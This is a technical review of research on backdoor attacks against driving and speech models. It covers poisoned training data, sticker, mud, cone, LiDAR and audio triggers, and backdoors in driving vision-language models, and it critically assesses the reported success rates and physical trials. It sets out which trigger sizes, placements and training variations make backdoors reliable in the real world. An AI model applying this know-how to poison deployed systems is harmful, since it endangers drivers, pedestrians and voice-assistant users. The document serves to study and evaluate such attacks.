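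This result alone doesn't show that a 10-pixel trigger is too small to learn, because the detector had never trained on one. On the example road, a sticker that appears 50 pixels wide at 5 metres appears only 10 pixels wide at 25 metres. An attacker who trained the detector only on the larger size could expect the backdoor to fail for most of the approach.

Training with triggers of several sizes largely solves the problem. *Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) makes a detector miss objects without changing any annotations. The attack puts triggers of one size in the background of the training images, so the detector learns to link the trigger with the absence of an object. Cheng, Hu and Cheng report success rates above 92% at a poisoning rate of 5%. Dunnett and colleagues obtained lower rates with this method, then tested it with triggers scaled to each object and also trained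 a version with triggers of random sizes.

| Detector | One size in training: same size in test | One size in training: scaled in test | Clean mAP | Random sizes in training: one size in test | Random sizes in training: scaled in test | Clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 61.8% | 38.2% | 35.7% | 61.6% | 61.9% | 35.1% |
| FCOS | 56.0% | 33.4% | 35.3% | 53.1% | 55.2% | 35.5% |
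| DINO | 50.7% | 32.2% | 44.1% | 78.2% | 79.9% | 38.5% |

Scaling the trigger to the object lowered the attack's success rate by 19 to 24 percentage points for detectors trained with a single trigger size, but not for those trained with many sizes. Training with random sizes hardly affected clean mAP on the first two detectors but lowered DINO's by almost six points.

*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reports a similar advantage for a trigger of variable size, which reached a success rate of 85.9%. With a fixed-size trigger, the rate fell from 50.4% to 31.2% as the trigger grew from 20 × 20 to 120 × 120 pixels. This fall seems to contradict the prediction that larger triggers work better. It could be another case of mismatch between training and test triggers, if the largest training trigger was the least like those in the test.

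Some attacks work even with very small triggers. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) attacks detectors that search for whatever object a user describes in words. The attacker trains additional inputs, called prompts, instead of retraining the whole detector. On a dataset of vehicles, the wrong-class attack succeeded 75% of the time at the smallest trigger scale, 0.05, where the trigger was barely visible. The attack that makes objects vanish succeeded every time at every scale tested, so trigger size made no difference in that test.

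### Placement on the object and in the image

Chan and colleagues moved the trigger from the top left corner to random positions in both training and testing, and concluded that placement does not affect success. With Faster R-CNN, the success rate changed from 88.2% to 88.3% for one wrong class, from 61.5% to 58.9% for all wrong classes, and from 67.3% to 67.8% for vanished objects. But this only shows that a detector can learn a trigger in many positions if its training data includes them.

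*DETOUR* tested a detector trained with the trigger only in the top left corner. The attack's success rate averaged about 4% over 144 positions across the image, whatever the trigger's size. Within an 80 × 80 pixel area around the original corner, however, it rose from 12.8% for a 10-pixel trigger to 51.3% for a 50-pixel one. This may be partly because a larger trigger still overlaps its original position after a small shift. A 50-pixel trigger moved 10 pixels right and 10 down still covers 64% of its original area, while a 10-pixel trigger covers none.

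The researchers then trained with photographs of a mug as the trigger, varying its position, size and viewing angle. The attack's average success rate across the image was 91.4% with a 50-pixel mug and 87.4% with a 70-pixel one, compared with 20.5% and 19.4% for triggers fixed in the corner. The researchers poisoned 30% or 70% of the training data, depending on the attack's goal, which is too much for an attacker who can alter only a little data.

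The *DETOUR* paper emphasizes how little this training harms clean performance, but a fixed trigger harmed it even less. At an IoU of 0.5, clean mAP was 72.2% without a backdoor. It averaged 71.0% across the six attack goals with the fixed trigger and 69.9% with the varied one. Nearly all the difference comes from one goal, creating false objects of no particular class.

Dunnett and colleagues studied trigger placement on traffic signs. Their own attack penalizes the detector during training whenever it correctly recognizes an object with the trigger, so the attacker must control the training process as well as the data. They tested a blue square placed either at fixed heights on the sign or at random positions within the sign's bounding box. A second test used photographs of real signs with physical triggers. The table shows how often the detector failed to detect the signs, with the result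 for fixed placement listed before the result for random placement.

| Detector | Clean mAP, no backdoor | Clean mAP, backdoored | Success, trigger added in software | Success, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 58.5% | 56.4% / 54.8% | 93.8% / 83.7% | 59.6% / 62.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.3% | 54.0% / 53.7% | 94.9% / 89.4% | 62.0% / 63.2% |
| DINO | 59.3% | 53.2% / 54.3% | 97.8% / 92.3% | 85.2% / 76.8% |
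| YOLOv5 | 60.9% | 57.2% / 54.8% | 93.0% / 87.1% | 65.6% / 68.8% |

Random placement lowered success by 5 to 10 points when software added the trigger. On the photographs, the detectors trained with random positions did slightly better in three of four cases, although the triggers there were at fixed heights. Switching from software-added triggers to photographs lowered success by 12 to 34 points, a larger effect than that of placement.

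Dunnett and colleagues also tested red and yellow squares, which resemble parts of ordinary road signs. This resemblance did not appear to weaken the backdoor on FCOS, where the success rates for changing a sign's class were 97.2% for red and 97.5% for yellow, compared with 93.1% for blue. This attack may be less sensitive to resemblance than one that relies only on poisoned data, because its penalty applies directly to correct answers on triggered objects.

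### Misjudged distance

Some driving models estimate the distance to the point shown in each pixel of a single camera image. Apparent size is one clue they can use, but it is ambiguous. With the example camera, an object 17.5 pixels high could be a 70-centimetre sign at 40 metres or a 17.5-centimetre sign at 10 metres.

In *BadDepth*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted what they describe as the first backdoor in a depth-estimation model. The training label is a depth map, which gives a distance for each pixel, so there is no single class label to change. They used a segmentation model to find the target object's pixels, changed the object's distance, and filled in the surrounding depths to keep the edited map plausible.

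Researchers often score clean depth estimates by the average relative error. If an object is 20 metres away and the model puts it at 30 metres, the relative error is 50%. But if that object fills 2% of the image and the other estimates don't change, the average rises by only one percentage point. A tester therefore has to score the target object separately, just as they have to check average precision for "person" to find a loss that is hard to see in mAP. The object's distance also matters, because an error of 10 metres is far more dangerous for a car 20 metres ahead than for one 100 metres ahead.

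### Triggers for laser scanners

A LiDAR sensor measures distance directly by timing the reflections of its laser pulses. It produces a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions, in which a detector finds objects and places boxes around them. The area of a LiDAR trigger matters mainly because it affects how many points land on the trigger.

If a sensor fires pulses 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically, its points at 10 metres are about 3.5 centimetres apart horizontally and 7 centimetres apart vertically. A patch 50 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres high receives about 62 points at that distance and about 4 at 40 metres. The count falls sixteenfold, as does the area of the sign in the camera image, but the distance measurements remain accurate.

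*Mirage* (2026) leaves the training labels correct and uses a cluster of points to make the detector mistake other road users for cars. In tests on cyclists, the detector reported a car in the cyclist's place in 83% of cases and nothing in another 15%. The study reports these rates both separately and combined, because missing a cyclist is dangerous whether or not a false car appears. Points at random positions sometimes made the detector miss an object or briefly report a car with low confidence, but only an optimized arrangement reliably made it report a car with high confidence.

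The detector's design also affected how well a trigger worked. Some LiDAR detectors merge all the points in a vertical column, so a trigger that looks dense from above can resemble a car. Another detector, SECOND, processes points at different heights before flattening the scene, which makes a trigger without a car-like shape less effective. False cars also appeared further from the intended place on SECOND, so *Mirage* accepted larger position errors for that detector, and success rates for the two designs are not strictly comparable.

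*MOBA* (2025) uses a material as the trigger. In training, the researchers simulate it as a thin, flat patch of points on a car's rear window, where a decal would look ordinary. The patch stands out in the laser data because glass returns few points. The attacker either deletes the car's box from the annotations or makes it much larger or smaller. With a resized box, the software still detects the car but may misjudge how much room it takes up.

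### Cameras and LiDAR together

*MOBA* also attacks models that fuse camera and LiDAR data, where the second sensor might protect against a trigger that affects only one. The attack adds the trigger to the LiDAR point cloud and leaves the camera image unchanged. A real decal would probably appear in both, so this tests the model rather than a physical object.

*BadFusion* (2024) instead uses a plain coloured square in the camera image as the trigger. It trained with 15 × 15 pixel triggers at a poisoning rate of 15% and tested sizes from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50. Larger test triggers worked much better for attacks that resize the detected box, with success above 97% at 30 × 30, but size had little effect on attacks that make the object vanish.

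The researchers attribute the gain to the number of trigger pixels that remain after the fusion step. A LiDAR sensor produces far fewer points than a camera has pixels, so a fusion model may use only the parts of the image that line up with a laser point. If one pixel in 25 lines up with a point, a 15 × 15 trigger contributes about 9 useful pixels and a 30 × 30 trigger about 36. The number of useful pixels can change with the positions of the laser points even when the trigger's size in the image stays the same. *BadFusion* found that training on a wider range of useful-pixel counts made the attack more reliable.

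Enlarging the trigger after training helped the attack here but hurt it in *DETOUR*, plausibly because the triggers had different patterns. A plain square looks the same at any size apart from its edges, while resizing a detailed pattern changes every patch of texture that the network has learned. A plain sticker may therefore work better as the car gets closer, while a detailed one may work only within a limited range of distances.

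### Driving models that answer in words

Developers have begun to use vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, to describe road scenes and plan what a car should do. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti with cross-lingual triggers and describes deliberate backdoors in these driving agents as largely unexplored. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections as triggers. Graffiti covers an area of a wall or sign, but a reflection can spread thinly over much of the image, so its strength may matter more than its extent.

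Evidence on patch size comes from outside driving. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024) tested square triggers 15, 20, 25 and 30 pixels wide in each corner, in the centre and at random positions. The attack worked in all 24 combinations, although the largest square has only four times the area of the smallest.

That study scores the text with standard measures of how closely it matches a reference answer. For driving, such measures can miss the errors that matter most, because "the light is red" and "the light is green" differ by one word. A late answer can also be harmful, even if it is correct. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* discusses latency attacks, which slow a model down by making it write more or do extra computation. A tester would have to time the answers to notice such an attack.

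### From separate frames to a moving car

An attack's success rate on separate images does not directly show how it would affect a drive. A car travelling at 15 metres per second takes two seconds to go from 40 metres to 10 metres from a sign. At 20 images per second, the camera records 40 images in that time, and the 7-centimetre sticker grows from 1.75 to 7 pixels. A detector may well find the sign in the early images, when the trigger is too small to work, and lose it only later.

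Driving software usually tracks objects from one image to the next and can keep an object in memory for a short time after its box disappears. Suppose a tracker drops a sign after five missed images in a row, and a backdoor hides the sign in 90% of images. If each image were an independent trial, the chance of missing five given images in a row would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. But neighbouring images are very similar, so the misses would tend to come in runs. An average over separate images doesn't show whether misses are scattered or consecutive, which can determine whether the tracker drops the sign.

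Other sources of information may correct the error. A map may record the stop sign, and LiDAR may detect a pedestrian that the camera model missed. Testing this requires recordings from all the car's sensors with the trigger reproduced consistently in each, which is harder than pasting a square onto a photograph.

The consequences of a detection error depend on the planner, the software that decides how the car moves. The car may brake gently for a falsely detected person 60 metres ahead but make an emergency stop for one 10 metres ahead. Its response then changes the next camera view, as it did when Liu and colleagues' simulated car steered away near a billboard. In a recording, the camera continues along the original route at the original speed whatever the detector outputs.

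## Trials in rooms and on roads

In a recording, software adds the trigger exactly as the attacker designed it. A real object or sound changes on its way to the network:

- Distance: an object looks smaller from further away, like the sticker on the example sign. A sound in open air loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so it is about 18 decibels weaker at 4 metres than at 0.5.
- Angle: a flat square turned 60° away from the camera looks half as wide.
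- Light: sun, shadow and rain change the trigger's colour and contrast.
- Echo: walls return delayed copies of a sound. A reflection that travels 5 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 15 milliseconds later, which can smear a short click.
- Noise: other sounds can mask the trigger, and loudspeakers and microphones weaken some frequencies.
- Timing: the attacker doesn't know when someone will start to speak.

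Most of these changes create a mismatch between training and use, like the one that made Li and colleagues' shifted image patches fail. Attackers who want a physical trigger therefore train on many variations of it.

### Demonstrations and measured rates

A video of a car leaving its lane shows that an attack can work, but not how often. If a trigger works in three out of three runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate has a lower limit of 29%. After 20 successes in 20 runs, the lower limit is 83%.

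To measure an attack's success rate, researchers have to count every attempt, including failures, and decide beforehand what counts as a success. As controls, they also need to run the backdoored model without the trigger, to see how often it fails anyway, and a clean model with the trigger, to see how often the object or sound causes errors without a backdoor.

### Two traffic cones

Han and colleagues wanted a trigger that would look ordinary beside a road, so they chose two traffic cones close together, one upright and one on its side, in the neighbouring lane near the boundary. They found no such arrangement in common traffic datasets, although a fallen cone could plausibly appear at roadworks.

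The researchers added the cones to training images in software, adjusting their size and spacing to suit the camera. In one version of the attack, they also redrew a lane boundary to lead into the lane on the left. They poisoned 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images (0.6% to 2.8%).

The other version keeps the annotations correct by exploiting the way lane models shrink images before processing them. One of the models reduces images from 1280 × 720 pixels to 320 × 180, a sixteenth as many pixels. Some shrinking methods rely mainly on a few of the original pixels, so slight changes to those pixels can make the shrunken image completely different. A person who checks the full-size image sees a right-hand bend with the correct annotation. The model receives a shrunken image that shows a left-hand bend with two cones but is still annotated as a right-hand bend.

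The attacker has to know which shrinking method the developer uses. Han and colleagues checked 21 public lane models and found that 20 used one of two common methods, so an attacker could include poisoned images for both.

They tested four models that detect lanes in different ways, using 50 clean images and the same 50 images with cones. The table shows the average angle between the true and predicted directions when the cones were present.

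| Model | No backdoor | Wrong annotations, 20 images | Wrong annotations, 100 images | Correct annotations, left bend read as right | Correct annotations, right bend read as left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° | 26.8° | 34.9° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° | 21.3° | 22.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° | 30.3° | 23.3° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° | 21.5° | 21.3° |

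Twenty wrongly annotated images were nearly as effective as 100 on three of the four models. Some of the attacks with correct annotations produced larger angles, but their false lanes and test images were different, so this doesn't show that they were more reliable.

An average angle also can't show how often an attack works. An average of 23° could mean that every prediction turned by 23°, or that half turned by 46° and the rest did not move. For the version with correct annotations, Han and colleagues inspected the test images and say that the attack worked on most of them.

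They claim a success rate of about 96% in their introduction, but none of their tables contains this figure. Their appendix describes the success rates they calculated from lane points as very low, which they explain by noting that the calculation covers every lane boundary in the image, while the attack affects only the car's own lane. Their accuracy figures fit this explanation. With wrong annotations, SCNN placed 94.4% of lane points correctly on clean images and 70.5% on images with cones. If the attack ruined one boundary out of four, accuracy would fall to about 71%. The attack may well have been reliable, but they show no data that supports the 96% figure.

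With 100 wrongly annotated images, PolyLaneNet's accuracy on clean images, measured by lane points, fell from 89.8% to 87.8%, while its average angle on clean images rose only from 2.7° to 2.8°.

Han and colleagues then placed real cones in a car park and on an ordinary road, in front of two vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned ground vehicle made by Weston. In one run, the small vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees. Other pictures show wrong predictions with the cones at different distances from the camera.

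The researchers do not report the number of runs or failures, so these tests are only demonstrations. They also did not measure how the backdoor responds to larger cones, a single cone or a pair placed elsewhere. The cones would probably not have caused the errors without the backdoor, since they barely affected the clean models in the image tests.

### A trigger without a fixed shape

*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) tests the cones in changing scenes and proposes BadLANE, an alternative attack that uses mud as the trigger. The researchers argue that a fixed pattern is a poor choice for a moving car because the pattern's appearance keeps changing. They took shades of brown from pictures of mud and scattered 900 brown pixels within a 100 × 100 pixel square, varying the shape and position from image to image. The pixels cover about 0.1% of a 1280 ×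 720 image.

To make the backdoor work in different weather and light, they trained a second network to generate triggers. For each clean image, it produces a pattern that affects the lane model's internal features in roughly the same way as mud in rain, snow, sunlight or shadow. Most of the poisoned images contain these generated patterns, and a few contain the brown pixels. Training the generator requires a clean model of the same type as the one under attack, so this attacker needs to know more than Han and colleagues assumed.

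BadLANE can remove all the lanes from the model's output, straighten them, rotate them (by 4.5° in the main test) or shift them sideways (by 60 pixels). The researchers define success as the share of the attacker's planned lane points that the model predicts to within 20 pixels. They reject the rotation angle as a measure because a larger error is not necessarily the one the attacker planned.

The researchers compared BadLANE with three earlier triggers: the cones, a white square and a picture blended into the image. Every trigger covered 900 pixels, and the poisoning rate was always 10%. They tested each attack in the original scene, with changes to the trigger's position, shape, viewpoint and size, and in sunlight, shadow, rain and snow. The table gives success rates averaged over these nine conditions and four lane models.

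| Goal | BadLANE | Cones | Average of the three earlier triggers | BadLANE's gain over that average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift lanes | 90.7% | 70.3% | 66.3% | 24.47 |
| Remove lanes | 94.6% | 40.5% | 33.4% | 61.16 |
| Straighten lanes | 92.4% | 92.2% | 92.0% | 0.45 |
| Rotate lanes | 86.5% | 76.5% | 72.0% | 14.53 |

The researchers claim an average gain of 25.15 points, which is the mean of the last column. It compares BadLANE with the average earlier attack, not the best one. Against the cones alone, the average gain is about 21 points. Without the goal of removing lanes, the mean gain over the three earlier triggers falls to about 13 points. An annotation with no lanes has no lane points, so the formula for success would divide by zero. The researchers must have scored that goal in some other way, so the average mixes different measures.

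On PolyLaneNet, the white square and the blended picture scored between 52.6% and 53.1% for shifting lanes in all nine conditions. A trigger with no effect would therefore probably score about 53%, and a score of 50% does not mean that an attack works half the time. The dataset's usual scoring gives credit at heights where neither lane has a point, which may be why this floor is so high. LaneATT's ceiling is about 95%. The raw percentages for this goal understate BadLANE's advantage, because its average score on LaneATT, 92.8%, covers about 95% of the range between floor and ceiling, while the cones' 70.5% covers about 42%.

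This table separates the results by condition to show where the cones failed. Each cell gives the success rate for shifting lanes, first with the cones and then with BadLANE.

| Model | Original scene | Trigger moved | Trigger resized | Sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94.2% / 94.4% | 55.3% / 86.5% | 92.7% / 93.0% | 51.4% / 92.0% |
| UFLD v2 | 94.9% / 94.7% | 56.8% / 71.5% | 93.8% / 93.7% | 50.8% / 94.3% |
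| PolyLaneNet | 89.2% / 86.7% | 61.2% / 78.1% | 88.3% / 70.2% | 52.4% / 85.0% |
| RESA | 96.1% / 96.4% | 54.8% / 88.5% | 77.0% / 94.6% | 56.3% / 95.9% |

In the original scene, the cones worked as well as BadLANE or slightly better on PolyLaneNet. Moving the cones removed most of their effect, which supports Han and colleagues' claim that the backdoor responds only to cones in the right place. Changing their size mattered much less, except on RESA.

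This comparison favours BadLANE because the other triggers stayed in one place during training, while the mud appeared at random positions. Training with the cones in many places might have closed much of the gap. A simpler version of BadLANE, without the generator, still scored 92.3% on LaneATT under changes of position, shape, viewpoint and size, while a brown square in a fixed place scored 71.3%. These two triggers differ in both shape and variety of positions, so the test can't show how much the lack of a fixed shape contributes.

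The generator helped the attack succeed when weather or light changed. Without it, the success rate under those changes fell by 5 to 10 points, depending on the model. It made little difference when position or viewpoint changed, and on two models the attack succeeded more often under those changes without it.

Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points on three models and by 2.1 on PolyLaneNet, roughly as much as with the earlier triggers. BadLANE's success rate for shifting lanes was 67% to 88% with a poisoning rate of 1% instead of 10%.

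In another test, ten mud patterns that were not in the training data also activated the backdoor. Ordinary dirt could therefore activate it by accident, as could rain and other everyday triggers. Testers could not measure how often this happens with a test set that has few muddy scenes.

### A robot car on an indoor track

BadLANE also measured the attack's success rate with a moving vehicle. A JetBot, a small robot car, ran a backdoored LaneATT model as it drove along a straight section of an indoor track at 1 km/h. The trigger was either an A4-sized sticker with a mud pattern, placed at random on the track, or dirt on up to 10% of the camera lens. A run counted as a success if the car left its lane.

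They made 20 runs for each combination of trigger and conditions, 180 in total.

| Conditions | No trigger | Mud sticker | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera level, ordinary daylight | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Camera tilted down 30° | 1 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Camera level, bright light | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Total | 4 of 60 | 55 of 60 | 49 of 60 |

The backdoored car left its lane in 7% of runs without a trigger (95% confidence interval about 3% to 16%), 92% with a sticker (about 82% to 96%) and 82% with a dirty lens (about 70% to 89%). These intervals assume the runs were independent. Both triggers clearly made the car leave its lane more often, but differences of one or two runs between lighting conditions or camera angles could easily be due to chance.

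The researchers did not test a clean model. An A4 sheet can hide much of the lane marking on a track built for a small robot, and dirt on the lens can blur it. A clean LaneATT model might also leave its lane in some of those runs, so the table doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the backdoor. The researchers also did not drive the car with the earlier triggers, so their claimed gain of 25.15 points comes entirely from edited images.

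At 1 km/h, a camera records 50 times as many images per metre as at 50 km/h, which gives a sticker far more chances to trigger the backdoor before the car passes it. All 180 runs used one car on one track, so they don't show how much the attack's success varies between vehicles or roads.

### Sounds that work at any moment

A physical sound trigger has to work no matter when it starts. *FlowMur* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) credits Shi and colleagues (2022) with the first sound backdoor that has this property. They trained the trigger and the speech network together and placed the trigger at a random point in each recording. An attacker using this method has to control the network's training and the whole dataset.

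FlowMur needs much less access. The attacker can alter recordings of the target word but cannot change their labels or see the rest of the training data. To design a trigger, the attacker trains a substitute network on the target word and a separate collection of other words. The attacker then repeatedly adjusts a short sound, placing it at random points in the recordings, until the substitute tends to output the target word. Finally, the attacker adds the sound at random points to recordings of the target word.

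FlowMur's trigger sound already misleads a network that has no backdoor, so it is partly an adversarial example. Some of the attack's success may come from this effect rather than from the poisoned data. Playing the trigger to a clean version of the target network would show how much comes from each.

Lan and colleagues tested FlowMur on ten English command words and eight Persian football terms. The trigger lasted half as long as the recording and had one-thousandth of the speech's energy, a speech-to-trigger ratio of 30 decibels. They poisoned 70% of the target word's recordings, which is about 7% of the English training set.

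| Trigger | English, clean accuracy | English, success | Persian, clean accuracy | Persian, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 97.2% | – | 97.8% | – |
| Whistle, fixed position in training | 97.0% | 36.2% | 97.8% | 25.8% |
| Whistle, random position in training | 97.1% | 56.7% | 98.2% | 56.3% |
| FlowMur | 97.2% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 98.3% |

Varying the whistle's position in training raised its success rate by about 20 points in English and 31 in Persian. The whistle still worked much less often than the computed sound.

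All three triggers succeeded more often as their duration increased from 10% to 100% of the recording's length, while clean accuracy stayed level. This matches the theory's predictions about trigger size. FlowMur did worse than the randomly placed whistle only at the shortest duration, 0.1 seconds for English. Lan and colleagues suggest that a shorter trigger must work at more possible positions, which makes it harder to compute. The whistle is distinctive even when very short.

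Making FlowMur's trigger quieter than 30 decibels below the speech also reduced its success without affecting clean accuracy. A higher poisoning rate increased success, but clean accuracy dropped sharply as the rate approached 100% of the target word's recordings, because few normal examples of that word remained.

### A quiet laboratory and a noisy restaurant

To prepare the attack for real rooms, Lan and colleagues used recorded background noise when computing the trigger and also added it to the poisoned recordings. They then played recordings containing the trigger through a loudspeaker and recorded them again with a laptop. They did this in a laboratory of about 4 × 5 metres with 38 decibels of background noise, and in a restaurant of about 8 × 6 metres with 50 decibels. The table gives the results at a distance of 1 metre.

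| Place | Loudspeaker and microphone | English, clean accuracy | English, success | Persian, clean accuracy | Persian, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | iPhone, MacBook | 94.8% | 82.7% | 88.0% | 80.5% |
| Laboratory | iPhone, Dell | 93.2% | 81.8% | 87.7% | 75.2% |
| Laboratory | Dell, MacBook | 95.0% | 83.8% | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| Restaurant | iPhone, MacBook | 72.7% | 63.6% | 69.9% | 60.7% |
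| Restaurant | iPhone, Dell | 71.0% | 61.4% | 69.0% | 59.4% |
| Restaurant | Dell, MacBook | 71.9% | 64.1% | 69.5% | 60.2% |

Attack success fell much more in the restaurant than it did with a change of equipment. Clean accuracy was also 18 to 23 points lower there than in the laboratory, so a user would have had trouble with the speech system even without an attack. Lan and colleagues also tested distances of 0.5, 2 and 4 metres. Attack success fell as the distance grew, especially in the restaurant.

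Training with background noise helped both the attacker and the user. In one comparison of backdoored models at 1 metre, it raised clean accuracy by 7.4 points and attack success by 8.1. A developer who tested the two in a real room would have found the one trained with noise more accurate.

The success rates are surprisingly high for such a quiet trigger. Lan and colleagues report a default volume of 55 decibels for all the sounds they played. If the trigger stayed 30 decibels weaker than the speech, as in the recordings, it reached less than 30 decibels, which is below the background noise even in the laboratory. It may still have been louder than the noise at frequencies where the room was quieter.

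In *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024) report a similar gap between edited files and physical tests. Their attack targets speaker recognition and the detection of "hotwords", the phrases that wake a voice assistant. They designed the trigger to tolerate differences in what people say and when the sound begins. The attack succeeded more than 98.2% of the time in files and more than 81.0% in physical tests. FlowMur's success rate on English commands fell from 99.8% in files to about 83% in the laboratory, and Dunnett and colleagues saw a comparable drop with traffic signs.

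### Six live speakers

An attack is easier with an edited recording than with a live speaker, because the recording fixes the trigger's timing and its loudness relative to the speech. Lan and colleagues therefore recruited three men and three women to speak to the backdoored English model in the laboratory. Each person said each of ten commands ten times without the trigger and ten times while an iPhone a metre away played it, for a total of 600 spoken commands with the trigger.

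For every speaker, clean accuracy was above 90% and attack success was above 79%. If each speaker's success rate comes from the 90 attempts with words other than the target, a result of 79% has a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 86%. This measured rate is more convincing than the ultrasonic phone test by Koffas and colleagues, in which the tone failed whenever someone spoke. But the trial covered only six people, one quiet room and one distance.

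The trigger was probably much easier to hear in this test than in the edited recordings, because at the default volume of 55 decibels it was about as loud as normal conversation. Lan and colleagues also ran a listening test, in which 20 volunteers judged recordings as clean, suspicious or unsure. When FlowMur's trigger was 30 decibels weaker than the speech, the volunteers called 68% of the recordings containing it clean, compared with 78.4% of the untouched ones. When it was only 20 decibels weaker, they called 32% clean. People in the room would therefore probably notice a trigger as loud as the one in the live test, although they might not recognize it as an attack.

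## Comparisons of several domains under one protocol

Larger patches and longer sounds tend to make attacks more successful, but separate image and speech studies can't show whether size matters equally in the two domains. Abad and colleagues tested patches that cover at most 0.64% of an image and poisoned at most 2% of the training data. Lan and colleagues tested sounds that fill 10% to 100% of a recording, at a poisoning rate of about 7%. The studies also used different networks and kinds of trigger.

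Studies like these could disagree about trigger size even if both domains followed the same curve. In the approximation by Flynn and colleagues, a trigger shifts the model's score by u/(1 + u) of a fixed ceiling, where u is proportional to the trigger's area and to the poisoning rate. If one team enlarges its trigger fivefold and u goes from 0.2 to 1, the shift rises from 17% to 50% of the ceiling. If another team starts at u = 4, the same enlargement raises the shift only from 80% to 95%, and that team might well report that size hardly matters.

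Liu and colleagues used one attack method on five networks but did not vary the trigger in the same way in each. A few later studies keep more of the design fixed, most of them from one research group at Delft University of Technology.

### One design for four kinds of input

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in networks that classify images, text, sound and graphs. A graph here is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them, such as the atoms in a molecule or a collection of papers that cite each other.

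For images, text and sound, the researchers ran one attack that changed labels and one that kept them correct and put the trigger only in examples of the target class. The table shows each trigger and how much of the input it took up.

| Input | Datasets | Trigger | Share of the input | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) | Square of random pixels, 4 × 4 to 12 × 12 | 1.6–18% of the area | 0.05–1.7% |
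| Text | IMDB (film reviews), AG News (news articles) | Phrase of 1 to 4 words | 0.4–2.0% of the words | 0.25–1.0% |
| Sound | Spoken commands, 10 or 30 words | 7 kHz tone, 20 to 80 ms | 2–8% of the duration | 0.37–1.5% |
| Whole graphs | AIDS (molecules), TRIANGLES (artificial graphs) | Small graph, 5 or 7 nodes in the main tests | About a third of an average graph's nodes | 15–20% in the main tests |
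| Single nodes | Cora, CiteSeer (papers and their citations) | 5 to 25 entries in a paper's word list | 0.35–1.7% of the list on Cora | 5–20% |

Trigger sizes and poisoning rates still differ a good deal between domains. The largest patch covers 18% of a Fashion-MNIST picture, while the longest phrase is 2% of a news article, and the main graph tests poison about ten times as large a share of the training data as any of the others. The results can therefore show whether attack success rises with trigger size within each domain, but they don't reliably show in which domain it rises most.

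### Images and text

With changed labels, the image attack succeeded about 100% of the time once 300 of the 50,000 training images carried the trigger, so a larger trigger could not noticeably raise the success rate. With 25 poisoned images, some trigger positions worked well at every size. For example, even a 4 × 4 patch at the left edge of Fashion-MNIST images had a high success rate.

The attack with correct labels was harder, so it shows the effect of size more clearly. On CIFAR-10, success rose with patch size in almost every setting. Each increase in the number of poisoned images helped the 4 × 4 patch, but going from 575 to 850 images did not noticeably help the 12 × 12 patch. This matches the trade-off between size and poisoning rate that the theory predicts.

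On Fashion-MNIST, the same attack stayed weak even with the largest patch. Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues suggest that the networks learn the features of each kind of clothing so easily that they do not need the trigger. They also note that a patch on a colour image changes three values per pixel instead of one. The first explanation fits the accuracy figures, since the networks classified about 94% of the clothes correctly but only 85% to 90% of the CIFAR-10 images. If every label is correct and the picture alone is enough to predict it, using the patch does little to improve predictions during training.

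The researchers placed the patch at the middle of the top, bottom, left or right edge, and the choice of edge made little difference in most image tests. They did not test the centre or corners, so this result does not conflict with the difference Abad and colleagues found between those positions.

For text, the researchers attacked two convolutional networks that begin with an embedding, which turns each word into a list of numbers. One network learned a small embedding during training, and the other used GloVe, an embedding already trained on six billion words of text. Longer trigger phrases usually succeeded more often, even where the attack mostly failed. In the network with the small embedding, the relation between phrase length and success rate looked linear.

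The best position for the trigger depended on the network. With GloVe, the trigger worked best at the end of the text, particularly when only 0.25% of the training texts were poisoned. With the small embedding, position made no difference on news articles, and the end was the worst place on film reviews.

News articles were harder to attack than film reviews when the poisoned examples kept their correct labels. Most words in a news article point to its topic, whereas only a few words in a long review show whether the writer liked the film. A trigger in a news article therefore competes with more of the ordinary features of the target class. The same may be true of clothes and photographs.

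### Sound

Unlike the ultrasonic tone in *Can You Hear It?*, a 7 kHz tone is audible and lies within the band that the original recordings cover. Attack success still rose with the tone's duration in almost every test with changed labels, which suggests that the earlier result did not depend on the clean recordings being silent in the tone's band. On ten words, poisoning 100 recordings (0.7%) gave nearly perfect success against the convolutional network.

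The tone worked best at the end of the recording for the LSTM, which processes a recording in order, but about equally well in all three positions for the convolutional network. Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues suggest that the spoken words may lie towards the end of the recordings, which would train the LSTM to give more weight to that part. But both networks trained on the same recordings, so the position of the words alone can't explain the difference between them.

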